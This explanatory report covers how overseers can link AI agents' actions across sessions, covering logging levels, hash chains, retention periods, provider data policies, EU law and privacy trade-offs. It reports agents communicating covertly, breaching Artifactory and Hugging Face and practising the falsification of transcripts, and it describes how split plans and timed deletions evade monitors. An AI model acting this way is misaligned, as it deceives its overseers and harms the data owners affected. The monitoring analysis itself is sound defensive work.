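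*Privacy-preserving record linkage* can also find near matches. In a method that Rainer Schnell and colleagues published in 2009, each organisation splits a value into pairs of neighbouring characters. For each pair, a secret formula shared by all participants picks a few positions in a long row of zeros and changes them to ones, so similar values produce similar rows. The package names "oaitest1" and "oaitest2" have seven character pairs each and share six, which gives a similarity of (2 × 6)/(7 + 7), or about 0.86. Comparing the encoded rows gives an approximation of that figure without showing either name.

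These rows leak more than private set intersection does. Common values produce common patterns, so researchers have been able to recover names by comparing how often patterns and surnames occur. The method also compares spelling, not meaning, so it would miss two prompts that make the same request in different words. An attacker can have a model reword every prompt with little effort, but a stolen credential must stay unchanged to work.

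### Who tells whom

AI companies currently have no general system for sharing such evidence with each other. Software flaws can be reported through a recognised route. OpenAI, for example, reported the flaws its agents had found in Artifactory to JFrog, the company that makes it. Information about agents' behaviour is mostly shared through public threat reports, direct contacts and the press. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. That agreement does not cover a service like RubyGems, which needed the information most.

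Volunteers have filled part of the gap. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they found one site after another within days of the wiki report. This works only for agents that write in public. It also depends on luck, since the wiki happened to keep nearly all of its old edits.

Companies still have few formal duties to report incidents involving their agents. After the wiki case, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the European code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event. Mowshowitz argues that disclosure should be mandatory, because a company should not decide alone whether the public learns about its own agents. This argument is strong where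 an outsider has suffered harm and cannot identify the source. A duty to report every odd action in a test would be harder to justify, and would make important reports harder to find.

Even a strict duty to disclose incidents would miss most divided plans, because it applies only once somebody considers an incident serious. Suppose the agent in session 1 runs on one provider's model, the agent in session 2 runs on another's, and session 3 uses an open-weight model on the thief's own computer. The first provider sees a routine export and the second sees a routine clean-up, so neither has anything to report. No provider sees the upload.

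The company that lost the data is better placed to start the search. It can give both providers the session times and file hashes, and they can search for those exact values without opening their other customers' records to each other. The company needs a known contact at each provider and some assurance of an answer. The providers need to be able to check that the request comes from a real victim, since a thief could use the same channel to find out what the providers know.

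## Choosing what to log, for how long and who may read it

A provider can search for the hash of a stolen file only if it recorded the hash when an agent handled the file. The other linking methods also depend on records that somebody decided to keep before there was anything to investigate. Keeping more records allows investigators to link more actions, but it takes more storage and exposes more about people who have done nothing wrong.

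### Four levels of logging

Each level in this table includes everything in the rows above it. The storage figures are for a service with 100,000 sessions a day.

| What the log contains | What an overseer can link | What stays out of reach | Storage per day | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account, time and network data | Accounts that share connections or payment details, or that act in step | Which agent under an account acted, and what it did | 0.1 GB | Shows who uses the service, when and from where |
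| Added instance and parent identifiers | Sessions that grew out of one request | Sessions that people started separately | 0.15 GB | Shows who delegates work to whom |
| Added tool calls and file hashes | Sessions that handled the same file or message, even in different organisations | Plans whose steps share no file; what users asked for | 10 GB | Shows file names, recipients and commands |
| Added full text, with the model's reasoning | Requests with similar content; agents that influenced one another | Work outside the logged systems; purposes that nobody wrote down | 90 GB | Shows everything users and agents wrote, including confidential documents |

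In the four-session example, file hashes and tool calls would connect the sessions, but account data and parent identifiers would not. The full text would also show what each user asked for, which might clear account B's user of suspicion.

A company that owns the files can therefore do most of its linking without keeping full text. A model provider learns less from tool calls and depends more on the text, because the customer's software usually runs the calls and the provider may never see the files.

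Even the smaller logs can harm people, because anyone who has a document can compute its hash and look up who else handled it. A theft victim can use this to find the thief, but an employer could also use it to find whoever leaked an embarrassing memo.

### A storage estimate

Suppose that each of the 100,000 daily sessions includes 100 tool calls and 200,000 tokens of text. Assume also that account and network data take up 1 kilobyte per session, the identifiers half a kilobyte, each tool call 1 kilobyte and each token 4 bytes. The daily totals are:

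- account, time and network data: 100,000 × 1 KB = 0.1 GB
- identifiers: 100,000 × 0.5 KB = 0.05 GB
- tool calls and file hashes: 100,000 × 100 × 1 KB = 10 GB
- full text: 100,000 × 200,000 × 4 bytes = 80 GB

A year of all four comes to about 33 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the service would pay about $660 a month to keep it, or about $74 without the full text.

These figures assume that the system stores each piece of text once. A model receives its whole context again with every call, so a log that saves each call in full repeats most of the text. If the context grows steadily to 200,000 tokens over 100 calls, the average call contains 100,000 tokens, and the session takes up 40 megabytes instead of 0.8. Storing the full text would then take 4 terabytes a day. Longer sessions, like many of those in OpenAI's July incident, would raise the total.

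Reading the logs can cost more than storing them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to summarise how people use Claude, and estimates that a run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Storing a year of logs in this example costs about $22 a day. Agents' transcripts are probably much longer than those conversations, so summarising them would cost more.

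### OpenAI's wider monitoring of reasoning

Logging full text is easiest to justify when the overseer owns the agents and the log contains no customer's words. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its agents had written during one of the training runs behind the main model. The more serious kind of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. The overall rate had stayed roughly constant, so an overseer who had only counted messages would have seen little change.

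OpenAI now monitors reasoning during the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check the reasoning, the tool calls and the order of events for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and similar behaviour. They are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert.

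OpenAI claims this system would have given it more than a day's lead on the Hugging Face breach, but that would have helped only if somebody had acted on the alert. The responders on 27 June let the evaluation continue, so OpenAI's new rule on pausing suspicious activity may matter as much as the extra monitoring.

Agents' reasoning may also become less informative once they expect somebody to read it. The agents in July believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and some practised falsifying them. OpenAI is adding records that don't depend on what an agent writes, including logs of network activity, data from sensors on the machines that run the agents, and alerts raised when an agent touches a tripwire.

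### Protecting logs from the agents they describe

The most basic protection is to keep the log where the agents can't reach it. The launching system or a network gateway can send each record to a separate machine that the agents have no credentials for. An agent can't alter a record after it is sent unless it breaks into that machine. But the record may be false from the start if the agent controls the program that writes it, so a gateway's record of an upload is better evidence than the agent's own report. The logging machine also needs its own administrators. A log inside Artifactory would have been open to the agents that took over Artifactory.

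*Append-only* storage accepts new records but blocks edits and deletions until a set date. If it works, it preserves every record it accepts, but some events may never be recorded. Somebody who controls the storage system may also be able to lift the restriction, and an agent could make the evidence hard to find by adding millions of useless entries.

A *hash chain* makes later changes visible. The hash of each record covers both that record and the previous hash:

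hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record and H is the hash function. In a toy version, each record is a number, and each new hash is the remainder when three times the previous hash plus the record is divided by 101. Starting from zero, the records 12, 30 and 45 give the hashes 12, 66 and 41. If somebody changes 30 to 31, the last two hashes become 67 and 44. Anyone who noted the original 41 can then see that the log has changed.

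If no other organisation holds a copy of the latest hash, an intruder who controls the log can change a record and recalculate all the later hashes. The company should therefore send the latest hash to another organisation regularly, perhaps every minute. The chain then proves that nobody has altered the records up to that point, but not that they were true or complete.

If a chain covers only the hash of each transcript, the company can delete the transcripts after 30 days and still keep the chain intact. If a copy of a transcript later turns up on a customer's server, an investigator can use the hash to check that it matches the original.

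The best way to check whether a transcript is true is to compare it with an independent record, such as a network log. Agreement between the two proves little if one was copied from the other or if the same agent could access both. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the investigator still has to work out which. Both may also miss the same event, such as data handed over on a memory stick.

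### Keeping records longer than the plan lasts

Suppose the customer-data thief works slowly. Session 1 exports the table on 1 September, session 2 reformats it on 20 September, and session 3 uploads it on 15 October. The company deletes each record after 30 days.

If the upload sets off an alarm, an investigator can trace it to session 2 and to a file called customers.csv. The company deleted the records of session 1 on 1 October, so no remaining record shows who exported the file or which table it came from. The company will delete the records of session 2 in five days unless somebody preserves them.

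The company has to keep records for at least as long as the plan lasts, plus the time it takes somebody to notice it and preserve the evidence. This plan lasted 44 days. If the company noticed the theft three weeks after the upload, it would need records going back 65 days.

The delay was about as long at OpenAI, where an agent left the first note for other agents in Artifactory on 12 May and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came 68 days later, on 19 July. OpenAI does not report losing records to routine deletion, but a strict 30-day limit on keeping logs would have removed any trace of that note by mid-June. The note was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but it helps explain how the agents had learned to communicate.

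Providers often keep suspicious material for longer than the rest. This helps little with a divided plan, because the early steps look too ordinary to flag. A controller who knows the deletion period can also wait until the records of one step are deleted before taking the next. Keeping tool calls and file hashes for a year would make that wait much longer, and in the storage example it costs about a ninth as much as keeping everything.

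### Zero retention and the providers' current terms

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It can also approve customers for zero data retention, in which case a stateful monitor has no earlier text from them to compare with a new request.

Anthropic restricted zero-retention contracts in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of retention for Mythos-class models, the company's most capable, even for organisations that otherwise have zero retention. Anthropic's stated reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards.

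OpenAI chose to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models, while Anthropic requires data logs, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls or, in a version still under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, OpenAI's staff learn only the type of activity and its severity, and the customer can decide whether to share more.

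Anthropic moved closer to this approach in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that customers would be able to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system had reached public beta by 25 November. During the transition, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. Others remain under the 30-day rule.

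Storage under the customer's control works well when the customer is the victim. If criminals steal a company's API key, the company has good reason to open its records. It works much less well when the customer is the attacker, who can refuse to share anything. OpenAI's staff would then know that a serious alert had occurred but could not show what caused it.

Plans that span several customers are also difficult to detect. OpenAI names coordination across accounts as a risk but does not explain in its announcement how the system would compare text that different customers hold. Private matching could find a file hash or stolen credential that two customers have in common, but it could not link two requests for different parts of one plan.

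### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require longer retention than these terms, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out that Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

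None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets two dates:

| High-risk systems | Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

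The EU AI Act does not explicitly require records that an overseer can link across agent instances. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that allow a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and help to identify risks. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those fields include the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result, but no identifier for the instance, its parent or related sessions. A regulator could argue that a multi-agent system is not traceable without such identifiers, but a provider could reasonably disagree.

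Many agents will also fall outside these duties, because writing code or tidying files is not in itself a high-risk use. It is unclear how far the law covers internal research. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data the Office needs to assess their compliance. Such an order could stop further deletion during an investigation but could not recover a session the company had already deleted.

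### Is linking users' sessions mass surveillance?

A provider looking for the few plans that are split across sessions also has to keep and compare the sessions of people who have no part in them. People ask AI systems about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and some use a second account to keep those questions separate from their name, which linking the accounts undoes.

The same records could also be used for purposes unrelated to safety, such as finding users who asked how to organise a union. A dishonest employee might run that search, or a government might demand it. A promise to delete data soon is only partial protection, because it can have legal exceptions. OpenAI, for example, removes API text from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the text. On this view, the only sure way to prevent such misuse is not to create the records.

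The objection hardly applies to OpenAI's test agents, which had no outside users. It applies somewhat to a company that logs its employees' agents, although the company also has a duty to protect the customers whose data those agents handle. It applies most to a model provider, because it serves millions of strangers and sees much of what they write.

A provider can look for patterns without having people read conversations. Clio, for example, has a model summarise each conversation without private details, then groups similar summaries. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, has a model describe each remaining group, and removes any description that still contains private information. In a check of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups.

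Clio has helped to catch coordinated abuse. It found a group of accounts all asking for search keywords on one topic, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. For safety work, including when it links accounts, Anthropic runs Clio without two of its main protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. The remaining safeguards are that few people may see the results and that, as of 2024, no account was banned automatically on Clio's output alone. Clio is also unsuited to detecting rare behaviour, so it would probably miss a theft spread over three sessions.

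Clio can leak private information even with all its protections on. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding their own conversations. They recovered the medical history in up to 65 percent of the invented medical chats they targeted, and the results they claimed were almost always correct. They assumed the attacker already knew the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and could read the published summaries.

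Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and has let three outside research groups use it, each on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only aggregated results. Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London, whose auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that only formal privacy guarantees would be enough. Their attack is a good reason to be cautious about publishing summaries. It matters less for safety runs, because their results stay inside the company, but users still have to trust the company's staff.

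**Staged access.** A provider can also give investigators access to its records in steps. After the upload in session 3, an investigator could use file hashes and identifiers to find sessions 1 and 2, and only then ask to read the transcripts of all three. The transcripts of session 4 and the day's other sessions would stay closed. Anthropic's retention policy has a simpler version, in which staff cannot read retained conversations by default and only a few approved reviewers may open flagged ones.

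Staged access works when an investigation starts from a file or a complaint. A monitor that groups requests by content has to process everyone's text before it can flag anything, so there staged access limits only what people read. This still helps, because a person can gossip about what they read or sell it. But users can still lose their accounts because of a machine's mistake, so they need a way to appeal.

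**Short retention of full text.** The provider could delete the text after 30 days and keep the identifiers and hashes for a year. A thief or a court would then find much less about each user. An investigator could still trace a file through a slow campaign, but could not reread the early requests or compare their wording with new ones. This would hurt the provider's investigations more than those of the company in the four-session example, because the provider has fewer file records to use instead.

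**Audit of searches.** Searches of the logs should be recorded too. Anthropic's policy states that every access to retained conversations is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. Such a log can show who opened a conversation and when, but not whether they had a good reason. To check that, the provider would have to record the reason for each search and have somebody outside the investigating team review a sample.

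Technical limits can make these promises less dependent on trust. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes combining encryption with *remote attestation*, which lets an outsider verify what software a distant machine is running. Customers could then check that only the approved monitor can decrypt their text. Tetali acknowledges that appeals, incidents and software updates remain difficult, and each may require an exception. An auditor should examine those exceptions most closely. The provider could test the auditor by planting a few improper searches and counting how many the auditor reports.
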